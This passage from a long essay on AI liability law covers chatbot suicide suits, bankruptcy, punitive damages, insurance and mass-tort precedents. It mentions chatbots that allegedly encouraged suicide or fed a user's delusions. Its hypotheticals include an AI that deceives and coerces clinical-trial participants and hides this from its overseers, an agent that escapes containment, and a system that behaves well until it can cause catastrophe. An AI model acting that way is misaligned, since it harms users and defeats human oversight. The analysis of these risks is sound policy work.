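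In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's negligence and product liability claims continue. She found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, because the company had released an app that created a foreseeable risk. She also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component of the product. Ramakrishnan notes that the January 2026 settlement also covered four related cases. The companies didn't disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

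Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of the model he used, GPT-4o. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and inadequate warnings under strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than a hundred times, that he had been suicidal before he began using it, and that he broke the company's terms of use.

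OpenAI's first two arguments concern causation. Courts long treated suicide as the victim's own act, which ended anyone else's responsibility, but many make an exception if the defendant caused the mental state that led to it. The Raines will need to persuade a jury that a differently designed chatbot would probably have saved their son. They have unusually good evidence because they found his conversations with ChatGPT after he died.

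Other families soon filed similar suits. On February 3, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put twelve suits, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Lawyers had first asked to coordinate eight cases. Five of those involved deaths, two involved minors, and four claimed that OpenAI had been negligent by breaking a statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers' petition cites California's criminal laws on manslaughter and on aiding a suicide.

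The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Judge Ethan Schulman does not appear to have decided that question or set a trial date, and none of the cases has reached a verdict.

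The case most like the hospital's is about Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her executor, First County Bank, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. Adams wasn't the user, and ChatGPT could have contributed to her death only through her son's violent crime. The bank's case is part of the coordinated proceeding. OpenAI has failed to stop a separate federal suit in which the son's estate is a plaintiff, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

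Plaintiffs have also sued over harms other than suicide and violence. In May 2026, a college student's parents alleged that ChatGPT had recommended the mixture of drugs he overdosed on (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026).

### Whether the suits changed the chatbots

Both companies made major changes while these cases were pending. The table sets each one beside the events that came just before it.

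| Change | Suits | Officials and press |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and new limits for minors | Garcia sues the same week | National press coverage the same week |
| December 12, 2024: Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | Two Texas families sue on December 9 | Texas's attorney general announces an investigation on December 12 |
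| September 29, 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines sue on August 26 | Wide press coverage from August 26, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry on September 11, a Senate hearing on September 16 |
| November 25, 2025: Character.AI finishes ending open-ended chats for under-18s, a change it announced on October 29 | More families sue in September | California enacts its companion chatbot law on October 13, and senators propose a ban for minors on October 28 |
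| January 20, 2026: OpenAI begins using age prediction to identify minors | Seven more suits on November 6, 2025 | OpenAI had announced the plan on the day of the Senate hearing |
| February 13, 2026: OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The same seven suits | OpenAI says few people still choose the model |

The evidence that a suit mattered is strongest for OpenAI's parental controls. On the day the Raines sued, the company said it was planning the controls, and a week later it promised them within a month. OpenAI may already have been working on them, but the suit probably sped up the work. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could not have prompted the promise, because the inquiry came later.

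Press coverage might explain it, but that coverage was partly a result of the suit. Reporters could quote Adam's conversations because his parents had made them public in a complaint. Lawsuits can therefore put pressure on a company long before a judge rules. The same pressure can arise without a lawsuit. In August 2025, Meta tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers two weeks after Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines had allowed "sensual" conversations with children. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, days after users complained and before any of these families sued.

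Public officials probably deserve more credit than the lawsuits for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats with minors. The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators, and it came a day after senators proposed to make such chats illegal. A company may prefer not to credit the people suing it, but Character.AI didn't settle until more than two months later. The evidence that lawsuits led to GPT-4o's removal is weaker still. The suits gave OpenAI a reason to retire the model, but companies routinely retire old models, and OpenAI had tried to replace this one in August 2025, before the Raines sued.

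The state suits against OpenAI began with Florida's in June 2026, too late to explain any of this. But in the summer of 2025, state attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety.

None of this shows how much safer the chatbots became. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, filed one of the October 2026 suits. Mathias died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and didn't end the conversation when Mathias wrote about suicide, which, if true, would mean the new safeguards failed to protect him.

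### Judgments and release dates

Adam Raine died in April 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten months after Raine's death, and after twenty months there had still been no trial. Garcia's case moved faster, but she settled before her trial, which was scheduled for November 2026, almost three years after her son died.

Coordination saves work in the long run, but it delayed the earliest cases. The February 2026 order suspended all twelve cases until they had a new judge, and barred new arguments over the complaints or discovery in the meantime. The judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

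Similar suits against social media companies suggest how long the rest could take. California's coordinated cases took roughly three years to reach their first trial, in early 2026. Jury selection for a second trial began that autumn, according to Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*. At that pace, the first ChatGPT trial would start in early 2029, and appeals could add years. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would still matter then, because it would probably apply to later versions, but a finding that OpenAI tested GPT-4o carelessly in 2024 would be much weaker evidence about the model it was selling by then.

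Courts can act much faster when the request is simple. On April 9, 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which applies to someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it. Within days, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But the order concerned one known user, whose account OpenAI had suspended the day before she sued. The hospital could not have asked for a similar order, because it didn't know about the criminal until its files were locked.

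## Catastrophic harm that no company could pay for

A plaintiff who wins still collects only what the developer and its insurers can pay. The largest AI accidents would cause more harm than any developer could pay for.

### The most a company can lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people and companies behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. They ignore any harm beyond what they own. Under strict liability, a company with very few assets takes no care, and companies take more care as their assets grow. Negligence works better for companies with moderate assets, because taking reasonable care frees them from liability. But below a certain level of wealth, companies are careless under either rule.

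Such companies also take on too many dangerous projects. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm.

With AI the numbers could be much larger. Suppose a developer's models carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. (For comparison with the $10 trillion, one estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion.) But if the developer is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is at most 0.1 percent of that, or $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion a year to society and no more than $500 million a year to the company. Even $500 million is probably too high, because a developer's market value depends on its future profits, and a catastrophe could wipe those out before a court divided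 the company's assets.

In the worst case, nobody would be left to sue, or the courts would have stopped working. Expected damages would then be zero, however rich the developer was. Its executives would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful apart from the law. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil argues that this reason isn't enough, because a company could see a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion as worth a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, even though everyone else would consider that a terrible bet.

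### What victims get from a bankrupt company

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle Megan Garcia's suit and four others. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Two years earlier, Google had paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology. Much of that money reportedly went to buying out investors, so injured users could no longer claim it from the company.

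Character.AI's bankruptcy auction in early December drew bids of about $52 million. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.AI holds. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a judge will consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

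According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, so that the buyers don't inherit the lawsuits. Families with unresolved claims would depend mainly on the sale money, which first has to cover the costs of the bankruptcy and any secured loans. Injured people usually share what remains with the other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what the company owes each. If $30 million remained and all unsecured claims totaled $90 million, a family owed $3 million would get $1 million. The court can't calculate the real shares until it knows how much money is left and how many claims are valid.

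Some families could recover more money if the company had liability insurance or if they can also collect from Google, which several of them sued. Shavell suggests extending liability in this way to a related company that has its own money and enough control to prevent the harm. The bankruptcy also pauses private suits against Character Technologies. State officials can generally continue cases that enforce safety or consumer protection laws, although the bankruptcy limits their ability to collect money.

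A far richer company can also fail to pay its victims in full. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old power line belonging to PG&E, a California utility. The resulting fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later, saying its liability for this and other fires could exceed $30 billion. It settled for $25.5 billion, including $13.5 billion for a victims' trust, half of it in PG&E shares. By 2024 the trust was paying about 70 percent of each approved claim.

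PG&E is an awkward example for supporters of both agencies and lawsuits. A state commission regulated the company, and California courts already made utilities pay for property that their equipment burned, even without negligence, but neither regulation nor liability prevented the fire. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and no executive went to prison. In 2019 the state created a $21 billion fund for future fires, half from the utilities' shareholders and half from their customers, with better terms for utilities that hold a safety certificate from regulators.

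### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil accepts that a court can't collect damages for a catastrophe after it happens, so he wants the court to collect them beforehand. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the same conduct risked a much larger disaster, the jury would add punitive damages for that risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system that is running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so the jury awards $10 million to compensate them. It then decides that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. (To limit such windfalls, a legislature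 could send part of the money to an AI safety fund, an option that Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also discusses.)

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect.
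- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

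Suppose a developer's agent escapes and destroys one firm's files, and the same developer's chatbot gives another firm bad tax advice. If EP is 1 for the escape and 0.2 for the advice, the developer owes five times as much in punitive damages per dollar of injury for the escape as for the advice.

The formula gives the right award only if CT is an average that includes the chance of no accident. The developer with $10 billion of expected harm already stands to lose up to $1 billion of it, so N is $9 billion. Suppose it also has a 10 percent chance each year of a single payable accident that would do $1 billion of harm. CT is then $100 million. If the accident happens, the victims' losses are ten times CT, so the punitive award is ten times N, or $90 billion. A 10 percent chance of paying $90 billion costs the developer $9 billion on average, which equals N.

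However, Weil also says that estimating CT means working out how much payable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, the victims' losses equal CT, the award is only $9 billion, and the average cost to the developer is $900 million. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because an award of $2 billion is right only if a payable accident was certain to happen. If the chance was 10 percent, the award should be $20 billion.

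The table shows how the punitive damages change as payable accidents become rarer. The risk of catastrophe stays the same throughout.

| Yearly chance of a payable accident | Award needed | Average yearly cost to the developer | Average yearly cost if the award is always $9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion | $90 million |
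| 0.5% | $1.8 trillion | $5 billion, because it can pay only $1 trillion | $45 million |
| 0.1% | $9 trillion | $1 billion, for the same reason | $9 million |

### Whether courts could make such awards

American judges would probably reject a $90 billion award under current law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and many developers that cause accidents will have shown neither. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The participants in Weil's clinical trial would get 200 times their losses. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and most victims of a hypothetical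 catastrophe would be outside it.

*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is a more helpful precedent for Weil. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more. However, the potential harm in that case was to the plaintiff rather than to millions of strangers.

Weil replies that the best reason for punitive damages is that ordinary damages would deter too little, which can be true even when a company acted without malice. Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, made a similar argument decades ago, and courts didn't follow it. Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect courts to accept his argument either, though he wants lawyers to try it. He is more hopeful about a statute, which would give developers advance warning and so meet one of the Supreme Court's main objections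 to huge awards. A statute might not meet the objection to punishing a company for harm to people outside the case.

The jury would also have to estimate the risk of something that never happened. It should ask what a reasonable developer would have thought when it released the model, so it can't treat the accident as proof that a catastrophe was likely. Weil expects each side to bring experts, who could rely on tests of what the model can do and how likely it is to do it. But if the plaintiffs' expert puts the risk at 0.2 percent and the developer's expert puts it at 0.002 percent, the award would be $2 billion under the first estimate and $20 million under the second.

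Weil thinks juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers will respond to the average award. This works only if the developer can pay whatever the jury awards. Suppose the correct award is $900 billion and juries are equally likely to say $300 billion or $1.5 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion would pay $300 billion or $1 trillion, which averages $650 billion.

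His reply that regulators know even less than juries is weaker here. Regulators also need an estimate of the harm, but a rough one is often enough. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk is worth requiring whether the expected harm is $3 billion or $30 billion, but the punitive award would be ten times larger in the second case.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the awards would make developers much more careful, because courts' estimates would vary widely and give little guidance on which risks to fix. A company might therefore decide that its money is better spent on lawyers than on safety.

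### Whether small accidents come first

Weil's method works only if accidents that a company can pay for are much more common than catastrophes. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times larger than the most a company could pay. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times that amount.

He gives some reasons to expect them. An AI system might pursue only its immediate task and not try to avoid getting caught, like the one that ran the clinical trial. Or it might try to take control of something important and fail. The July attack on Hugging Face is arguably a real example. Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the attack involved weakened safeguards and a breach of containment, as the worst scenarios would. The accidents don't have to happen,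 as long as developers expect that they might.

But some catastrophes may come without warning. A model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon may never have injured anyone before, and a sufficiently capable system could behave well until it was able to cause a catastrophe. Weil concedes that liability would then deter too little. If there were strong reasons to think warnings unlikely, he would consider requiring an agency to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

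Developers might also try to prevent only the small accidents. Weil accepts that this could happen in the comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), and relies on the formula to discourage it. The formula helps if courts use the average that includes the chance of no accident. Cutting the chance of a payable accident from 10 percent to 5 percent would then double the award, so the developer would save nothing on punitive damages. This stops working once the chance falls below 0.9 percent, because the award then exceeds the developer's $1 trillion. If courts used the actual harm instead, the award would stay at $9 billion, and any reduction in small accidents would save the developer money.

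The formula also measures how closely an injury is tied to the catastrophe, which helps because it puts most of the punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would make a catastrophe less likely. But a developer could still hide an accident or pay the victim to keep quiet, and the threat of a $90 billion award would make both very tempting.

### Paying for the risk in advance

Under Trout's alternative, every developer that trains a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, whether or not an accident had happened. The government would cover losses too large for private insurers. If the fee matched the expected harm, the developer in the example would pay about $10 billion a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $5 billion a year, the same as the benefit to society.

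A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, then survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each one is. The survey would reward people whose answers were more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest too. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so officials could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The fees would help fund safety research.

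Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing and that a government couldn't pay for human extinction either. His plan also needs a competent agency from the beginning, to choose the questions, set the fees and prevent developers from colluding.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Private insurance makes more money available to victims, but a company that can't pay for its accidents has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would not have had to pay without insurance.

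A legislature can make insurance compulsory, as nearly every state does for cars. In Shavell's model, this works well if insurers can see how careful their clients are and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company pays the same premium whatever it does and takes no care. Without insurance, it would take more care because its own assets would be at risk.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' monitoring outweighs the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers can do more good in industries where companies are already too careless. He thinks frontier AI is one such industry, because developers are racing for market share and many founders are overconfident. In other industries, insurers have inspected clients, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. But they have also underpriced risks to win business, and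 encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that a single specialist insurer would be best, ideally one owned by the developers it covers and limited to catastrophic risks. He doesn't expect this to happen unless the government requires it. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, since the developer would still bear the risk.

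Some ordinary insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One worry is that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. But Weil notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that Lloyd's underwriters cover losses from chatbot errors. He describes these policies as smaller than the ones he wants.

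Weil prefers his own compulsory insurance proposal to the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors, because developers would hire the auditors, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money if it underestimates a risk. Under his proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, and the insurers would assess the models. Policies would last a year, and a major new training run would trigger another assessment.

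Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring potential victims against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This seems a bigger concern for users, who would pay for developers' insurance through higher prices, than for bystanders who never buy the product.

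Compulsory insurance would help the victims of small companies much more than those of large ones. Weil told AXRP that policies currently tend to top out at around $10 billion. That would probably cover every claim against Character.AI, but it would add only 1 percent to what a developer worth $1 trillion could pay. Insurance would also barely change how the developer handles the largest risks. If the annual chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the insurer's expected loss on a $10 billion policy is $10 million a year, whether the catastrophe would do $10 billion of harm or $10 trillion.

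Weil agrees that premiums won't reflect such extreme risks, because the insurer couldn't pay the damages either. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

### The nuclear model

The United States has insured nuclear power against catastrophe since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses. After a serious release of radiation, companies must give up their main defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

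Because every nuclear plant owner pays for a bad accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the industry founded its own body to inspect plants. An article in Lawfare proposes shared liability for frontier developers, to help manage technology that changes faster than regulators can respond. If five developers worth $1 trillion each shared the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe, victims could collect up to half of their losses, instead of the tenth that one developer could pay. But if the developers agreed to slow a dangerous project, they could face more antitrust suits like the one that chatbot subscribers filed in September.

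Weil likes the shared payments but not the cap, because a company that owes nothing above the cap has no financial reason to prevent larger accidents. He thinks the cap is more defensible for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, though he blames their rules for almost stifling the industry. Trout objects that the government charged plants for its share of the coverage according to their power output, so running a plant more carefully didn't lower the fee.

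Price-Anderson also operates alongside an agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, inspects them and can shut them down. The insurance pays victims if an accident happens anyway. If Congress gave AI developers a similar liability cap without a similar agency, it would weaken one of the few incentives they have to avoid a catastrophe.

### Victims in other countries

An AI catastrophe could injure people in dozens of countries. Their courts could order an American or Chinese developer to pay, but victims couldn't easily collect if the developer had few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Such treaties would do little about harm from a government's own AI systems, because governments are generally immune from suit.

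The international system for oil spills avoids some of these problems. Its treaties make a tanker's owner strictly liable up to a limit and require the owner to carry insurance. If the damage is greater, victims can claim from an international fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea. But the fund has a limit too. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available, while a Spanish court later put Spain's losses at more than €1.5 billion. Spain also won a judgment against the ship's London insurer, but an English court refused to enforce it in 2023.

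A similar fund for AI could collect from frontier developers and pay victims wherever they lived, so a clinic in Kenya wouldn't have to sue in San Francisco. Even a fund of $100 billion would cover only 1 percent of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so it would mainly help with smaller disasters. If it charged developers by revenue, it would do little to prevent disasters, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same sales. To charge by risk, as Trout proposes, the fund would need officials who could assess each developer's models, and the United States and China would both have to allow those assessments.

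## Diffuse harms spread over many people

A developer with plenty of money may never pay for the harm it does if that harm is spread over enough people. Claims over such harm fail for different reasons, depending on what the victims have lost.

Sometimes each person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. If an AI billing agent overcharges ten million customers by $8 each, the victims are easy to find and the mistake is easy to prove, but nobody will spend thousands of dollars to recover $8. When private data leaks, people whose data nobody has misused may also lack an injury for which a federal court would award damages under *TransUnion*.

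In other cases the injuries are serious but nobody can trace them to their cause. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly bad advice about blood pressure, and 1,100 of its users have strokes in a year when 1,000 would have had them anyway. The chatbot caused 100 strokes, but no patient can show that theirs was one of them, so each claim fails on causation.

Harm to something people share, such as fair elections, public knowledge or the supply of jobs, may not count as a legal injury. If thousands of AI-run accounts spread lies about a candidate, every voter has the same complaint, and federal courts usually refuse to hear such a general grievance. A graduate who can't find work because companies use AI agents instead of junior staff has a more personal loss, but no claim against the developer, because selling a cheaper substitute for someone's labor isn't a tort.

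### Joining claims together

A class action can solve the billing problem, unless the customers agreed to arbitrate their claims one by one. The judge must first certify the class. In a federal suit for damages, the lawyers must show that:

- there are too many victims to sue together in the ordinary way
- the victims share important questions of law or fact
- the people who lead the case have typical claims and will represent the others properly
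- the shared questions outweigh the individual ones
- a class action is better than the alternatives

The overcharged customers should pass, because the same fault hurt them all and the company's records show what each person lost. The stroke patients probably wouldn't pass. A jury could decide for all of them at once whether the developer had tested its medical advice carelessly, but it would have to decide separately what the chatbot told each patient, whether the patient followed the advice, and whether something else might have caused the stroke. The Supreme Court rejected a huge asbestos settlement for similar reasons in *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997). Some members of that class had cancer and others had no symptoms, and they had breathed fibers from different products for different lengths of time.

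Lawyers suing over AI seem to be choosing between class actions and separate suits based on the kind of harm. Bernard and Hendrix report that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action on October 13, 2026, over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. A dispute about one company's data practices suits a class action much better than the chatbot injury cases do, and families have filed those separately.

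Separate cases can still share a judge, as the ChatGPT injury suits in San Francisco do. The federal version is called multidistrict litigation. Each plaintiff keeps their own claim, but they pool the cost of documents and experts. If that common work costs $20 million, one person with a $500,000 claim could not pay for it, but 3,000 people could split it for about $6,700 each. Judges then try a few representative cases, called bellwethers, so both sides can estimate what the rest are worth.

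### When nobody can identify the cause

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a tumor. About 200 companies had made DES, mostly to the same formula, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a part of her damages equal to its market share unless it could prove that her mother hadn't taken its pills. Over many cases, a company with 30 percent of the market would pay about what it would have paid if every victim had known who made the pills.

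Market-share liability, which some courts have applied to makers of the drug DES, is poorly suited to compensating someone who loses money to a phishing email that an unknown AI model wrote. DES was equally dangerous whoever made it, but AI models differ in what they will help a criminal do. A developer with 30 percent of users might account for 5 percent of the phishing or for 60 percent. If courts divided damages by market share, careful developers would pay for harm caused by careless ones, and no developer could reduce what it owed by improving its safeguards. Several states' courts have rejected the rule even for DES.

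Market-share liability also assumes that the victim knows what kind of product caused the injury. The stroke patients don't know that much, so they would need statistics. If R is the rate of strokes among the chatbot's users divided by the rate among similar people who don't use it, the chance that the chatbot caused a particular user's stroke is roughly

(R − 1) / R

If something raises the risk of a harm by 10 percent, the chance that it caused any one victim's harm is about 9 percent. A plaintiff normally needs to show a chance above 50 percent, which means the risk must have more than doubled. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this test to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the families lost because they couldn't show that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

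Under this rule, the developer pays nothing for 100 strokes. If R were 2.5, the chance would be 60 percent and every patient could win, including the 40 percent whose strokes had another cause. Courts could make the developer pay the right total by awarding each of the 1,100 patients 9 percent of their losses. They rarely do so, except that many states let patients collect damages for a chance of survival they lost through a doctor's carelessness.

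Unlike people who breathed a chemical, people who use chatbots have a transcript of their exposure. The 9 percent figure therefore greatly understates the strength of the evidence available to a patient whose chatbot told her to stop taking her pills. The figure matters most when the influence is subtle or the injured person never used the system.

### Public nuisance

Public nuisance comes closest of any legal claim to covering harm to something people share. A defendant commits a public nuisance by unreasonably interfering with a right held by the general public, traditionally by blocking a road or polluting a river. The government can sue without showing which resident got sick, and can ask for a court order to stop the nuisance or for money to clean it up.

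Private people can generally sue over a public nuisance only if it hurt them in a special way. California's civil code contains this rule, so the four nonprofits trying to halt frontier development will have to show such harm as well as meet the standing rules. Attorney General Bonta, who included a public nuisance claim in the suit he filed against OpenAI in November, won't have to show special harm.

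The main dispute is whether public nuisance law covers products. Critics say that if selling a harmful product can be a public nuisance, the claim has no limits and judges will use it to avoid the ordinary rules of product liability. Supporters answer that some products harm whole communities in ways no individual's claim can reflect. California is one of the more promising places to argue this. Its courts held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar claim in 2008.

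### Tobacco

Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the first smoker sued in 1954. Over the next four decades smokers brought hundreds of cases, but the companies paid no damages. The companies told jurors that smokers had chosen to smoke, and they spent so much on each case that many plaintiffs gave up. In 1996 a federal appeals court broke up a nationwide class of addicted smokers, partly because the members' experiences and the laws of their states differed.

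In May 1994, Mississippi sued tobacco companies for the public money it had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies' best defense, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was much less useful against a state. Mississippi also didn't need to identify which patients' cancers smoking had caused, as long as someone could estimate the total cost of treating those that it had. Florida's legislature changed the law that year so that the state could prove its case with statistics and divide the damages among companies by market share.

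Four states, including Mississippi and Florida, settled with the tobacco companies for about $40 billion. The other 46 settled in November 1998 for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies gave up billboards and cartoon characters, agreed not to aim advertising at young people, and immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack. They also had to post online millions of internal documents uncovered in the litigation. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003, though taxes and public campaigns also contributed.

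### Opioids

Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Patients who became addicted began suing within a few years and mostly lost, in part because the company blamed them for misusing the drug. Cities, counties and states then sued over the cost of the opioid epidemic, and more than 3,000 of these cases came before one federal judge in Ohio.

Some of the most important rulings went against governments. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but in 2021 the state's highest court threw out the award, holding that public nuisance law doesn't cover making and selling a lawful product. Two Ohio counties won $650 million from CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, but in December 2024 the state's highest court ruled that a statute had abolished this kind of claim, removing the basis for the award.

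Governments nevertheless secured more than $50 billion in settlements. Johnson & Johnson and three distributors agreed in 2021 to pay up to $26 billion. The three pharmacy chains agreed in 2022 to pay over $13 billion nationally, two years before the Ohio ruling. A doubtful legal theory can therefore yield large sums if companies settle before the highest courts reject it.

Under the 2021 deal, Johnson & Johnson stopped selling opioids and the distributors had to share data that would expose suspicious orders. These changes came 25 years after OxyContin's launch. Doctors had been prescribing fewer opioids since about 2012, and by 2021 illegally made fentanyl was causing most opioid deaths.

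### Climate change

State and local governments have been suing oil companies over climate change for about nine years, but none of the cases has reached trial, according to Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*. The city and county of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in April 2018, thirty years after the scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun. They accuse the companies of hiding the dangers of fossil fuels and want them to help pay the local costs of heat, fires and floods. It is hard to identify anything the companies have changed because of these suits.

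The oil companies in the Boulder case argue that federal law prevents states from applying their own tort law to worldwide emissions. Colorado's highest court disagreed in May 2025, and the US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on October 5, 2026. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several justices appeared skeptical of the companies' broadest theory. Chief Justice Roberts noted that people can often sue in their own state over conduct that affects many states. Justice Kavanaugh, however, pointed to precedents that limit states' power over pollution from elsewhere. The Court may also decide that it is too early to hear the case, which would send it back to Colorado's courts.

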